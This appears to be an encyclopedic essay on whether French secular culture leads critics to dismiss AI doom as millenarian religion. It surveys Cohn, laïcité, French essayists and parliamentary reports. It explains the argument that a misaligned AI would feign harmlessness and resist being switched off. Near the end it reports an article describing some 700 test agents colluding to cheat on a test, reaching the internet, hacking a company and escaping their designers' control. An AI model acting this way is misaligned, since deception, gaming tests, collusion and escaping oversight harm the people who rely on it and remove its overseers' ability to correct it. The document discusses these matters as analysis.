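# Secularism and the reading of AI doom as millenarian religion in France

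## AI doom, millenarianism, laïcité and the claim that links them

AI doom is the forecast that advanced artificial intelligence may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Such an outcome is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Journalists and critics often call people who hold this view doomers. In France, a number of essayists, philosophers and journalists describe AI doom as a religion of the end times, and some of them use the word millenarianism. France also has laïcité, the legal separation of church and state, and a long tradition of public argument against religious belief. One claim linking these facts is that secular culture has taught the French to see AI doom as a religion and dismiss it. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, since several have more than one meaning.

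### The argument for AI doom

The AI doom argument is that companies are building increasingly capable AI systems, and one may eventually surpass the ablest people at most intellectual work, including AI research. It could then improve itself faster than anyone could follow, a process that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others call an intelligence explosion. Nothing guarantees that its goals would suit human beings. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, including people, because nobody gave it a reason to stop. According to the "instrumental convergence" thesis, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to appear harmless until its makers had permanently lost the ability to stop it.

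Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, retells most of these steps as a critic and calls the resulting superintelligence "quasi-magical". But the argument requires only a system that is far better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, and one can dispute, without bringing in magic, whether such a system is possible.

Two related ideas are more hopeful. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding or control, and optimists expect an age of abundance to follow. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. Only some doomers share these hopes, which matters for the comparison with religion.

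### Eschatology, apocalypse and millenarianism

Eschatology is any doctrine about the end of the world and what follows it. In *Millenarianism*, the theologian Svenungsson (2022) treats apocalypticism as one kind of eschatology and millenarianism as one kind of apocalypticism. Apocalyptic believers hold that history follows a fixed course, that the present age is close to its crisis, and that the good will triumph when evil is judged. Millenarians also expect a period of peace on earth before the last judgment. This expectation comes from chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, in which Satan is bound for a thousand years while the martyrs return to life and reign with Christ. Most modern writers use "millenarianism" more loosely, to mean the belief that an imminent upheaval will end the present world and begin a perfect age for a saved group.

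The Greek *apokalypsis* meant a revelation or disclosure, and "apocalypse" came to mean a great catastrophe only later, according to CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements. CDAMM now counts any belief in the "impending or possible destruction of the world" as apocalypticism, including secular beliefs. This definition is broad enough to cover both AI doom and a forecast of nuclear winter. CDAMM adds a secondary element, that knowledge of the end comes from a divine or supernatural source. AI doom lacks this element because its advocates offer premises that an opponent can attack one by one.

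French scholarship uses the term "millenarianism" more strictly. In *Une traversée du millénarisme occidental*, the historian Delumeau (1999) defined it as the hope of a thousand years of earthly happiness and expressly distinguished it from the expectation of catastrophes around the year 1000 or 2000. Millenarians of every period expected to live through catastrophes, but only as the way to something better. By this standard, a person who expects extinction and nothing after it is not a millenarian. A French writer who applies the word to AI doom is either using it loosely or claiming that a hope of paradise lies behind the fear.

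CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) borrows several types of millennialism from the scholar Catherine Wessinger, and the avertive type fits the doomers better. In catastrophic millennialism, redemption comes through the destruction of the present order. In progressive millennialism, people work towards the perfect society. Avertive millennialism is the belief that the right human response can prevent the catastrophe. Someone who campaigns to halt the building of superintelligence resembles the avertive type, but so does anyone who warns of a preventable disaster, which limits the category's usefulness.

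### Cohn's five marks

The British historian Norman Cohn offers a stricter test. His book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), published in French as *Les Fanatiques de l'Apocalypse*, traced heretical and revolutionary movements in Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, he had interrogated members of the SS in Vienna after the Second World War and came to believe that ideological fanaticism had made many of the twentieth century's crimes possible. He treated millenarianism as a type of belief in salvation, in which salvation is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous.

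All five of Cohn's criteria describe a salvation, so they are an awkward fit for AI doom, which ends in death. One can still apply them, first to the catastrophe and then to the hope of a singularity.

Cohn used "collective" to mean that the faithful enjoy salvation as a group. Extinction would also be collective, but it would kill doomers and sceptics alike, so belief would save no one. The hope of a singularity is closer to Cohn's meaning, since its advocates promise benefits to all humanity. Thelot objects that mind uploading and escape from the planet would be available only to those who could afford them. In that case, salvation would depend on wealth rather than faith.

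"Terrestrial" is easy to apply. Extinction and an age of abundance would both happen on Earth. The word fits a digital existence outside the body slightly less well, although that too would run on hardware somewhere.

"Imminent" meant both soon and sudden. AI doom is sudden in the version with an intelligence explosion, but not in versions where people hand over control gradually. Nearness is not part of the argument; Thelot's own summary has only "There will come a time". Many doomers do give dates, often close ones, so imminence fits particular forecasters better than it fits the forecast, and the same is true of the optimists.

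By "total", Cohn meant a change that brings perfection, not just improvement. The hope of a singularity that ends scarcity and death meets this criterion about as well as any medieval prophecy did, but AI doom is total only in the destruction it predicts.

The remaining criterion is "miraculous", by which Cohn meant brought about by supernatural agencies. One wording of his definition also requires believers to consciously regard those agencies as supernatural. Neither doomers nor optimists see superintelligence that way. They expect engineers to build it and the laws of physics to apply to it. A critic may reply that superintelligence still fills the role of a god, but the critic would then be adding the supernatural element.

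Cohn himself did not treat the lack of a miracle as decisive. According to CDAMM, he found the old fantasies again under the "pseudo-scientific veneer" of Nazi racism and Stalinism: an elect race or class sure to triumph, an enemy of immense and frightening power, and prophecies that could not fail. A superintelligence could fit the role of the enemy. An elect is harder to find among people who expect everyone to die. One possibility is the few researchers who might be able to give the machine the right goals, whom Thelot casts as rescuers.

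The hope therefore fits Cohn's scheme fairly well but the fear fits it badly, and critics get a full match by combining them. Thelot does this in six stages: a flawed human condition, a prophecy of liberation through technology, a time of trials, a risk to human survival, a rescue by technologists, and utopia. The prophecy and the utopia come from the optimists, and the risk to survival comes from the doomers. Some people do believe in both, but as alternatives, with the outcome depending on the machine's goals. Thelot describes the cataclysm in both stories as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is a fair account of Revelation, but in the argument for AI doom the cataclysm would make paradise impossible, and people campaign against it because they think they can prevent it.

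### Three things that go by the name of French secularity

Laïcité in the strict sense is law. The statute of 9 December 1905 separated the churches from the state, and its first two articles contain the principle (Legifrance, *Loi du 9 décembre 1905*, 1905). Under Article 1, the Republic assures freedom of conscience and guarantees free worship, restricted only in the interest of public order. Under Article 2, it does not recognise, pay or subsidise any religion. The statute does not use the word "laïcité" as a term of reference, but the Conseil d'État (2004), the highest administrative court, regards the idea as the statute's keystone. The constitutions of 1946 and 1958 later declared the Republic *laïque*. In *La loi de 1905 n'aura pas lieu*, the historian Baubérot (2024) divides laïcité into two ends, freedom of conscience and non-discrimination, and two means, state neutrality and the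 separation of religious authorities from the state.

Neutrality is a duty of the state, local authorities and public services, but not of the people who use those services, as the government explains on info.gouv.fr (2019). A columnist who calls AI doom a religion is therefore not applying laïcité in any legal sense. If AI doom were a religion, Article 1 would protect its adherents, and a neutral state should not tell them that they were wrong.

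Low religious practice is a separate matter, because it concerns how people live. In *Sécularisation et laïcisation*, Baubérot distinguishes laicisation, which governments bring about through law and institutions, from secularisation, the mostly unintended process by which religion stops setting the norms for a whole society. He borrows an example of secularisation from the sociologist Karel Dobbelaere. From the fourteenth century, clocks began to free timekeeping from church bells, though nobody had set out to weaken the Church. Baubérot argues that laicisation has dominated in France and secularisation in England, so a country can go further in one process than in the other. Falling church attendance is one sign of secularisation, and it need not involve any opinion about religion, since many people stop going to Mass without having an argument against it.

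The theory comes from secular rationalism, the outlook that treats religious belief as error and science as the standard of public argument. The deputy Maurice Allard argued forcefully for it in 1905. According to *Les sept laïcités françaises* (Baubérot, 2016), Allard saw religion as in essence the "oppression of consciences", a principle of authority opposed to free examination, and thought separation should free citizens from it. Aristide Briand, who steered the bill, answered that Allard wanted the state to suppress the churches. The deputies rejected Allard's proposal by 494 votes to 68, and later adopted Article 4, which respected the churches' own forms of organisation, by 374 to 198. Briand was a freethinker too, as were the leading figures of all four positions that Baubérot describes, but they wanted different laws.

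Allard's view lost in parliament but survived in the culture. Baubérot finds a modern version in the books of the philosopher Michel Onfray and in the weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, where a conviction about religion merges with the defence of laïcité. The freethinkers' association Libre Pensée, by contrast, attacks religious dogma but keeps that fight separate from laïcité. Anyone who says that laïcité makes the French hostile to AI doom probably has Allard's tradition in mind. In that tradition, a religion is a belief that people hold on authority and shield from examination, so calling AI doom a religion is a serious charge that accuses doomers of refusing to argue.

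### The claim in three links

The religion comparison is the claim that AI doom, or the community that believes in it, resembles a religion, a cult or a heresy. The claim that French secularity explains the French dismissal of AI doom requires three causal links involving this comparison, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

The readiness link is the claim that secular culture encourages a habit of seeing religion in doctrines that do not profess to be religious. Scholars and polemicists call such a doctrine a secular religion when they think it has a religion's structure or function. State neutrality gives hardly any reason to expect this habit, except perhaps through the state's efforts to monitor *sectes*, the French word for religious groups that the speaker regards as harmful. Low religious practice could strengthen or weaken the habit, since people who have little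 contact with religion may be slower to recognise its forms. Secular rationalism is the plausible source. Millenarian belief has been marginal in European Christianity since the nineteenth century, according to Svenungsson, while it remains vigorous among American evangelicals. This counts against a simple version of the link, because an American critic can compare doomers with living believers, while a French critic must rely mostly on historical accounts.

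The classification link connects that habit to the judgement that AI doom is a religion. If the habit is general, the same writers should also describe other things as religions, such as environmentalism or faith in the market. A writer who describes only AI doom this way probably has a more specific reason.

The dismissal link is the step from classifying AI doom as millenarian to refusing to examine the forecast on its merits. A writer who examines the argument and judges it improbable has not dismissed it, however rude the vocabulary. Thelot makes the inference openly, writing that the similarities with older prophecies "indicate that the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". This appeared in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American body, so the inference does not require French secularity. Classifying a belief as millenarian also does not compel a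 writer to dismiss it. Delumeau spent a whole book on millenarians, declared that he had not treated them with irony, and only afterwards gave his reasons for thinking an earthly paradise an illusion.

### Rival orders of cause

Even if many French authors both compare AI doom to religion and dismiss it, the dismissal may have come first. An author may doubt the forecast on technical or political grounds and then use religious language to express that doubt. CenSAMM notes that liberals have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and the right as fanatics, and the rivalry probably came before the language. A third factor, most obviously distrust of Silicon Valley, might also produce both the doubt and the comparison. An author who thinks that American technology companies exaggerate the power of their products will doubt predictions of catastrophe as well as promises of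 miracles, and can easily call the whole sales pitch a religion.

These possibilities lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | The comparison causes dismissal | Doubt comes first | Distrust of Silicon Valley causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The comparison appears before any other objection to AI doom | Technical or political objections appear before the religious language | Attacks on the companies come first; doubt and comparison follow, in either order |
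| Believers | Religious authors, for whom "religion" is no insult, dismiss AI doom less often even when they make the comparison | Belief makes little difference; believers who doubt the forecast use the comparison too | Believers who distrust the companies write much as unbelievers do |
| Authors who fear AI | They avoid the comparison, or lose their fear after adopting it | They seldom make it, since they have no doubt to express | They may turn it against the companies' promises and go on fearing the technology |
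| New evidence | The author takes a new result or accident as one more omen and does not reconsider | The doubt shifts with the evidence, and the comparison fades with it | The response depends on the source: company claims count for little, independent findings for more |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. Publication dates are a poor guide to whether the doubt or the comparison came first, because an author can doubt something for years before writing about it, and a first article may contain both. The second row is harder to interpret when the author is religious. A Catholic, for example, may call AI doom a religion and mean it as an insult, because they see it as a false rival to the true faith. People can also hold on to a doubt despite new evidence for reasons unrelated to religion, so their stubbornness alone does not show that the comparison is responsible.

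Authors who fear AI offer the clearest test of whether calling AI doom a religion means dismissing it. Someone who calls talk of superintelligence a religion but still thinks AI could do terrible harm, including the loss of control that doomers predict, has not dismissed AI doom. If the author fears only surveillance or unemployment, the case is much weaker evidence, because the author may still have dismissed AI doom.

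The orders can also combine. A writer who already doubts AI doom may compare it to religion merely to express that doubt, and the comparison may then lead a reader with no prior opinion to dismiss AI doom without looking at the argument. Dated texts can help show whether the writer's doubt came before the comparison. Testing the effect on readers would require showing people the same forecast with and without the religious label and seeing whether they judge it differently.

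## What secular French critics have written

French critics who describe AI forecasts as religion are criticising different things. Some attack the fear that AI will kill everyone, while others attack the promise that it will make people immortal, or the investors who talk about the end of the world while paying for data centres. The claim about French secularity concerns only the fear, and an author who mocks the promise of immortality says little about the risk of extinction. Some critics add a technical objection to the religious comparison, and others add only a suspicion about financial motives. Their arguments do not appeal to faith, whatever they believe in private.

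### Ganascia and the "new millenarianism"

*Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017) treats the singularity as a myth, and its subtitle asks whether artificial intelligence is something to fear. Ganascia was then a professor of computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris. The blurb in an online listing of the e-book, probably written by the publisher, refers to "ce nouveau millénarisme" (this new millenarianism). According to the blurb, this is a threat to humanity "and/or" the promise of a transhumanity, and will probably spread.

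That "and/or" puts two groups under one label. The blurb mentions Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who worried about such machines, and the hope of reaching a kind of immortality by uploading minds to computers. By Delumeau's definition, only the people with that hope could be millenarians, so the label fits the singularity as a whole better than it fits AI doom.

*The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution* (Ben-Ari, 2017), a review from July 2017, supports this reading. Ben-Ari, a neurobiologist, writes that Ganascia draws a "striking" parallel with the monotheistic religions "and their credo in a better world", which is a creed that belongs to the optimists. He takes the parallel further, calling the promoters of AI pseudo-scientists who serve as apostles and saying that their modern version of monotheism has a scientific sheen. He considers this a serious problem for scientists, "those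 who still believe in data, universality of science and progress".

This is secular rationalism in Allard's tradition, which sets science against religion. Ben-Ari also objects that the forecasters ignore the external factors behind such large changes, as well as the wars, famines and global warming that could shorten lives. The general point is sound, because a trend continues only while its causes last. But Ben-Ari applies it to promises about life expectancy, and someone can expect AI to kill everyone without believing that people are about to live much longer. His text, the most openly rationalist of these, is therefore poor evidence about the dismissal of AI doom.

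Meanwhile, Ganascia was studying how AI might cause a disaster. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), a parliamentary report published the same year as his book, describes a project he had been running since 2016 with Thierry Berthier, who worked on cyberdefence, and Olivier Kempf, of the institute IRIS. The three were working through a concrete scenario in which AI systems drift and set off a military crisis. They assumed the systems had no will to do harm and no wider understanding of their surroundings or their own activity. They considered only capabilities that existed or were in development, notably in programmes run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The danger in the scenario comes from a chain of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless alone.

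Nothing in that chain has to be intelligent, which is the main difference from AI doom, where a very capable system pursues a goal and resists correction. Ganascia evidently did not think AI was safe. He seems to have distinguished between failures that an engineer can assemble from known parts and a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe. This is some evidence that he doubted the singularity on technical grounds and would have done so without the religious comparison. It is not evidence that he took AI doom seriously, since an accidental war falls far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

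### Gnostics, Joachites and a materialist's god

Other critics of transhumanism prefer to call it Gnostic. Gnosticism usually refers to a family of ancient religious movements whose followers saw the material world as a prison and hoped to escape it through special knowledge. The comparison is appealing because people who want to upload their minds seem to want to leave their bodies behind.

*Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*, a scholarly article, objects that critics often describe transhumanism as gnosis but rarely explain the term, which transhumanists do not use for themselves. It tests two transhumanist ideas, the rejection of the body and the singularity, against a definition of gnosis from the philosopher Hans Jonas. It concludes that transhumanism is correctly viewed in religious terms but is hard to view as a form of gnosis. It suggests a different ancestor, the twelfth-century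 abbot Joachim of Fiore, who expected history to reach a third and final age, that of the Holy Spirit. If that is right, transhumanism is closer to millenarianism than to Gnosticism, because Joachim's followers looked forward to a better age within history and had no need to escape from the world.

The exercise shows that a scholar can treat the comparison as a hypothesis, test it, and partly reject it. However, it concerns transhumanism, and a doomer who wants to stay alive in an ordinary body fits neither description.

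A few years before Ganascia's book, Kammerer (2013), a philosopher at the University of Paris IV, took the comparison much further and reached the opposite conclusion. *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* is written from the point of view of an atheist materialist, who denies that any god exists or has existed and holds that nothing exists outside the material universe. Kammerer argues that such a person should take seriously the possibility of a theogony, the coming into being of a god, or at least of a being of a divine type. He says his case does not depend on metaphysical reasoning.

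The position is less odd than it sounds, because an atheist can deny that a god exists now and still think that something with godlike powers could be built. A materialist who thinks that minds are physical systems has no reason in principle to treat the human mind as the upper limit. People can still disagree about whether engineers will get anywhere near such a being, but that disagreement is about engineering.

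Kammerer's argument is hard to reconcile with a link between secularism and dismissal. He is French, he reasons from atheism, and his comparison is more theological than anyone else's, yet he uses it to argue that readers should pay attention. One philosopher cannot show what is typical, but his example shows that a French secular writer can compare AI to a god and still find the subject worth examining.

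### The apocalypse as a sales pitch

Thibault Prévost is a freelance journalist who has covered new technologies for French media for about ten years. The subtitle of his book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (Prévost, 2024) translates as "why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". According to the French blurb, AI start-ups now sell investors the idea that the end of time is imminent. In this story, AI would become so intelligent that it would be divine, able to save humanity or annihilate it. The blurb also describes Silicon Valley as traditionally fertile ground for eccentric spiritualities.

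The publisher, Lux, begins its English description in 2023, when the people who had developed generative AI, and grown richer by it, announced that their product could wipe everyone out and called for a moratorium on research. As Lux summarizes it, Prévost argues that they are "playing messiah" to keep the public in shock and awe and to keep control of the tool. In his view, the tool has no power to end the world, but it does seriously threaten people's freedom and civil society.

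The blurb is full of religious terms, including prophets, a messiah, a divine machine and the end of time, but its reasoning is about money and power. That reasoning would work just as well if the blurb had compared the companies to arms dealers. A company chief who says his product might destroy the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which investors like to hear.

A commercial motive is a good reason to distrust a company chief but a weak reason to reject what he says. A locksmith profits from warning about burglars, but his warning can still be true. The argument also doesn't apply to people who had nothing to sell, such as Hawking and Bostrom, two academics whom Ganascia's blurb lists among those who took the prospect seriously. And calling for a moratorium is a strange way to sell a product, unless the seller expects the rules to hurt his competitors more than himself.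 Prévost's publisher hints at something like this in the phrase about keeping control.

The unqualified claim that AI "cannot bring about the end of time" needs to be supported by an account of what the systems can and cannot do. Evidence about the motives of the people who sell them is not enough.

Prévost's case fits an explanation based on distrust of Silicon Valley better than one based on secular culture. He suspects the companies, and that suspicion could explain both his doubt about extinction and his religious vocabulary. He is plainly worried about AI, but his worry is about freedom and civil society, so it does not show that he seriously considered the case for AI doom. A secular reflex, if there is one, may show in the remark about eccentric spiritualities, which invites French readers to see Californian technology as another Californian cult. But that remark appears in a blurb,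 and the argument does not depend on it.

### Apocalypse as a political ideology

Nastasia Hadjadji writes about the political economy of digital technology, and Olivier Tesquet is an investigative journalist at the magazine *Télérama*. Their 2025 book, *Apocalypse nerds*, is about how the "techno-fascists" took power. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, a long interview about the book, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) define technofascism as authoritarian libertarianism combined with a fascistic exercise of power. Their central figure is Peter Thiel, the investor behind the surveillance company Palantir. Others include Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

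Much of their religious vocabulary simply describes people who say they are religious, which requires no theory of secular religion. Thiel, who relies on biblical references, wrote in the *Financial Times* about the apocalypse in its Greek sense of revelation and has given seminars on the Antichrist. Hadjadji and Tesquet also cite Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz, who presents venture investment as direct participation in the coming of the kingdom of God.

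The journalists Hadjadji and Tesquet say the owners of the big technology companies believe in transcendence through the machine and want to pass every limit, including death. They borrow the term palingenesis, the rebirth of a political body through purification, from the historian Roger Griffin, and find it both in transhumanist talk and on the religious right. They liken the fortunes of the rich to a sign of divine election. They also give the apocalypse an economic meaning, saying that it, like venture capital, lies between time and its end. They call the venture capitalist's bet "fundamentally eschatological". In their account, an investor backs a hundred ideas and expects ninety-nine to fail, but the hundredth may make him immensely rich and perhaps save humanity.

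This last comparison is very loose. A drug company that tests a hundred molecules in the hope of one cure makes the same bet, and few people would call that eschatological. The passage gets its force from the biography of Thiel, who has a bunker in New Zealand in case things go wrong.

Hadjadji and Tesquet discuss theology at length, but their conclusion is about material interests. One of them offers a reading, described in the interview as more Marxist, in which too much attention to ideology helps to hide a fairly ordinary material enterprise: "As so often, ideology serves as a veil." While the public discusses the Antichrist, Thiel invests in uranium enrichment, because the AI industry will need enormous amounts of energy. Hadjadji and Tesquet recommend reading his portfolio as a political manifesto, and they want the left to concentrate its resistance on data centres, resource extraction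 and the private ownership of infrastructure.

Hadjadji and Tesquet use religion to expose a motive, much like Prévost, but they warn against taking the religion too seriously. They argue that the faith is partly a distraction and that readers should look at the money, whereas Ganascia argues that the forecast deserves less trust because it looks like a faith.

They hardly discuss AI doom in the interview. When they speak of people who live the present as an "existential threat", they mean people who fear the collapse of civilisation or the erasure of the West, and they add that the end of the world these people announce is often a projection of their own. These fears are different from the fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Several of the people they criticise want AI to advance faster, including Andreessen, who wrote a manifesto of techno-optimism. The interview may convince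 a reader to oppose Palantir's contracts, but it doesn't address whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

Jean-Louis Missika, one of the interviewers, objected to the political argument. He said that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that the other company heads joined Trump out of pragmatism and would adapt if power changed hands. If he is right, only a handful of people hold these eschatological beliefs. The authors also report a division within the coalition. National conservatives, for whom transcendence means God, gave the technologists a cool reception at a recent conference because salvation by machine competes with the salvation they already believe in.

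### What the parliamentary office means by "demystified"

On 14 March 2017, OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, unanimously adopted a report on AI. Its rapporteurs were the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. The report's title calls for an AI that is under control, useful and "démystifiée".

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, trace the public alarm to an open letter of January 2015, signed by 700 researchers and entrepreneurs. They write that no serious argument supported its warning about AI turning malicious, but that it still reinforced "irrational anxieties". They blame the press for sensationalism, and films for having already given the public a distorted picture. They do not count superintelligence among the risks of the short and medium term, and write that in the long term the reality of the threat "is not certain".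 Several media figures have "prophesied" that it is imminent, which the rapporteurs consider fantasy.

"Prophesied" is the religious word, and a heading in the full report by de Ganay and Gillot is blunter: "Un prophétisme dystopique indémontrable scientifiquement", a dystopian prophetism that science cannot demonstrate. But in the preceding heading, the rapporteurs concede that the singularity may be a risk in the long term. They reserve the language of prophecy for people who say the danger is close, a distinction that matches Cohn's criterion of imminence.

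The demand for scientific demonstration is also less damaging than it looks, because nobody can demonstrate a forecast about an unprecedented technology in advance, even a reassuring one. De Ganay and Gillot predict that humanity is heading for augmented human intelligence much more than for an AI that competes with people. They may turn out to be right, but nobody could have demonstrated either their forecast or the prophecy in 2017.

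The report is interesting for an earlier chapter on security and robustness, in which de Ganay and Gillot discuss the loss of control of AI systems and say that it calls for research. They mention that Google had raised the problem in 2016 that learning agents might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, and was developing the idea of a "red button" to deactivate such systems. They insist that it must always be possible to stop a robot, and illustrate the point with the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, who tells his master, the prophet Jeremiah, "undo me!"

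An agent that learns to avoid interruption is a case of instrumental convergence, one of the steps in the argument for AI doom. The rapporteurs accept this step as an engineering problem but reject the claim that a system clever enough to make the problem fatal is coming. Their judgement is about dates and capabilities, and most of it does not depend on the word "prophetism".

De Ganay and Gillot also had practical reasons for demystifying AI. They write that the need for social acceptability strongly constrains French research, and they think unfounded catastrophist visions are largely responsible. The first of their fifteen proposals is to avoid too strong a legal constraint on AI research, the seventh is to encourage European champions, and the fifteenth is to be vigilant about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of AI. They wanted France to develop the technology and saw public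 fear as an obstacle. A government office in a devout country with the same industrial ambitions might have made similar arguments.

After ChatGPT, OPECST returned to the subject in *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024). Its rapporteurs, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, open with a spectre haunting the world, an echo of the *Communist Manifesto*, and repeat that AI feeds both irrational anxieties and excessive expectations. They blame science fiction for fears that are "not always justified", which is milder than the 2017 report's "unfounded" visions. The two reports had different rapporteurs, which may be all that explains the change of tone.

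Sabatou and colleagues argue against existential risk on the grounds that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities in all areas, remains an uncertain hypothesis. Its supposed scientific basis includes the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers add data and computing power, and they consider these laws fragile. They contrast Elon Musk's fears for humanity with the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who held that the AI of the day lacked common sense and real autonomy and was very far from the singularity. These claims are about the systems of 2024, and readers would need to check them against later ones.

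In the full report, Sabatou and colleagues also argue that because general intelligence is possible but not certain, the singularity and existential risk are less probable still. The reasoning is valid given its assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether the risk deserves attention. If somebody gives general intelligence a one in two chance, and thinks it would then lead to catastrophe one time in five, the chance of catastrophe by that route is one in ten, which is alarming when the outcome is the end of humanity. The argument also assumes that general intelligence is a necessary step, which may not be true for every way of losing control.

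The 2024 report examines AI doom rather than dismissing it, and finds it improbable. The rapporteurs sort the participants in the debate into techno-pessimists, moderate pessimists and techno-optimists, and they spend about five pages on the techno-pessimists and roughly a page on each of the other groups. The chapter's heading mentions "scenarios à la *Terminator*", a disrespectful comparison with a film.

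### Reason, superstition and the missing laïcité

Laïcité plays no visible part in these arguments. If OPECST had regarded AI doom as a religion in the legal sense, the principle of neutrality would have given it, as a public body, a reason not to comment on whether the belief was true. De Ganay and Gillot instead judged it by the standard of science. On the opening pages they quote Marie Curie as saying that nothing in life is to be feared and everything is to be understood. The motto is rationalist, but it opposes fear and does not mention the churches. The 2024 report takes its motto from Georges Bernanos, a Catholic novelist who complained that progress had moved out of man and into technique.

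Ben-Ari comes closest to opposing reason to superstition. Hadjadji and Tesquet appeal to the Enlightenment and describe Europe as the last bastion of its democratic tradition, by which they mean elections, deliberation and international law. Their opponents are the heirs of Joseph de Maistre and the other enemies of the French Revolution, and the dispute is about democracy more than belief.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that opposes industrial technology, adapted the title of its *Écrasons l'infâme* from Voltaire's slogan against the Church, "écrasez l'infâme" ("crush the infamous thing"). The text complains about a series of seminars that the Catholic University of Lille held in 2016 and 2017 under the title "Transhumanisme(s) en question(s)". In the group's view, the plural and the "questions" amounted to a suspension of judgement, and so to a first concession to the partisans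 of a technological superman. The group uses Voltaire's anticlerical language to argue that the Church has been too gentle with a dangerous technology, not to dismiss the danger.

Some of the religious vocabulary may carry little religious meaning. In French, a "prophète de malheur" is anyone who keeps predicting disaster, like a prophet of doom in English. Libération (2025) introduced the philosopher Éric Sadin, a severe critic of AI, as a man whom some people see as a "prophète de malheur", and the newspaper was hardly proposing a theory of secular religion. De Ganay and Gillot may be using the same worn-out metaphor when they write that media figures have "prophesied" superintelligence. If so, the word is not evidence that they classified anything as a religion.

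French writers also apply the religious reading to subjects other than catastrophe. A note from IRIS (2026), the institute of international relations where Kempf worked, discusses a chapel in Lucerne where a computer stands in front of the confessional. It argues that to believe in the age of AI is also to believe in the machine, and that religion becomes a service because the machine offers clarity and an immediate answer where faith relied on silence and mystery. The note does not discuss catastrophe. Together with the texts on immortality and venture capital, it gives some support to the idea that French writers generally read technology in religious terms, and less to the idea that they aim this reading at AI doom.

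Texts that stand out for their religious language cannot show how common that language is. Measuring that would require counting all the French authors who discuss AI doom, including those who never mention religion. These texts also cannot show what caused the comparison with religion, because their authors usually express both secular convictions and distrust of American companies. The influence of secular rationalism would be easier to isolate in the journals of associations that defend science and reason in public, such as the Association française pour l'information scientifique (AFIS) and the Union rationaliste, if one compared what they publish on AI doom with what they publish on other alarming forecasts.

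| Author | Religious term and its target | Independent argument | Conclusion | Appeal to laïcité or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganascia | Millenarianism, in the blurb; a monotheist creed, as Ben-Ari reports it. Target: the singularity, as threat and as promise | Parallel work on AI accidents that need no superintelligence | The singularity is a myth | Scientific expertise |
| Ben-Ari | Apostles and preachers. Target: promoters of AI and of longer life | Forecasts ignore external causes, wars and famines | Pseudo-science is posing as science | Reason against religion |
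| Kammerer | Theogony. Target: a future being of a divine type | A case that claims not to rest on metaphysics | An atheist should take the possibility seriously | Atheist materialism |
| Prévost | Prophets, messiah, end of time. Target: heads of AI companies | They profit from the fear | AI cannot end the world but threatens freedom | Neither, in the publisher's summaries |
| Hadjadji and Tesquet | Eschatology, salvation by machine. Target: Thiel and other investors | Investments, state contracts and energy | Ideology is a veil; oppose the material power behind it | Enlightenment, in the sense of democracy |
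| de Ganay and Gillot | Prophecy, prophetism. Target: people who say superintelligence is near | No proof of imminence; loss of control is a research problem | Near-term superintelligence is a fantasy; the long term is open | Science against irrational fear |
| Sabatou and colleagues | None in the synthesis; a comparison with *Terminator* in the full report | General intelligence is uncertain and scaling laws are fragile | Existential risk is possible but improbable | Science against irrational fear |

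## French authors who argue from faith or who still fear the technology

If secular culture makes the French call AI doom a religion and ignore it, we would expect few Catholics to use the religious comparison as a reproach, and few people who fear the technology to use it at all, since it makes their fear look foolish. Yet some French authors in each group do use it this way, and at least one belongs to both groups.

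### Durano and the millenarian heresy

The philosopher Marianne Durano published an article on Aleteia, a Catholic website, in September 2026. She opens with Jacob Coxon's figure of a ten per cent risk that AI will exterminate humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest, and she adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, backed him on the BBC the next day. She points out that these are people who build AI, not gloomy critics of technology.

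She also reports as fact the best-known incident of that summer. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but nearly 700 of them worked together to cheat on the test, got onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Durano, they exchanged almost 70,000 messages and completely escaped their designers' control. Up to this point, she sounds like a doomer.

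She describes the people behind the technology in religious terms. She cites the philosopher Denis Moreau's book *Tous hérétiques ?* for the view that transhumanism is just the latest form of millenarianism, which she describes as a Christian heresy that announces the approaching end of the world and the survival of a few self-proclaimed elect. Her evidence includes Peter Thiel's talk of the Antichrist and the luxury bunkers of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. She also points to billionaires who father children by the dozen, and likens their hopes to a heretical version of the 144,000 elect in the Book of Revelation.

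The comparison works only for Durano's elect, because they apparently expect to survive. Neither a bunker nor a large family would help against a superintelligence that wanted the Earth's resources, so a billionaire who relies on them is probably preparing for something else, such as a war or a pandemic. The heresy charge may fit Thiel, but it does not fit Coxon, whose ten per cent figure opens the article.

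Durano ends by addressing the forecast itself. She argues that AI has no existence of its own and is not a mythical character with evil designs. Humans feed and program it, so the real conflict is between humans. She thinks engineers who present it as an autonomous, almost religious being are excusing themselves, and she asks why they don't unplug the machine if they fear it so much.

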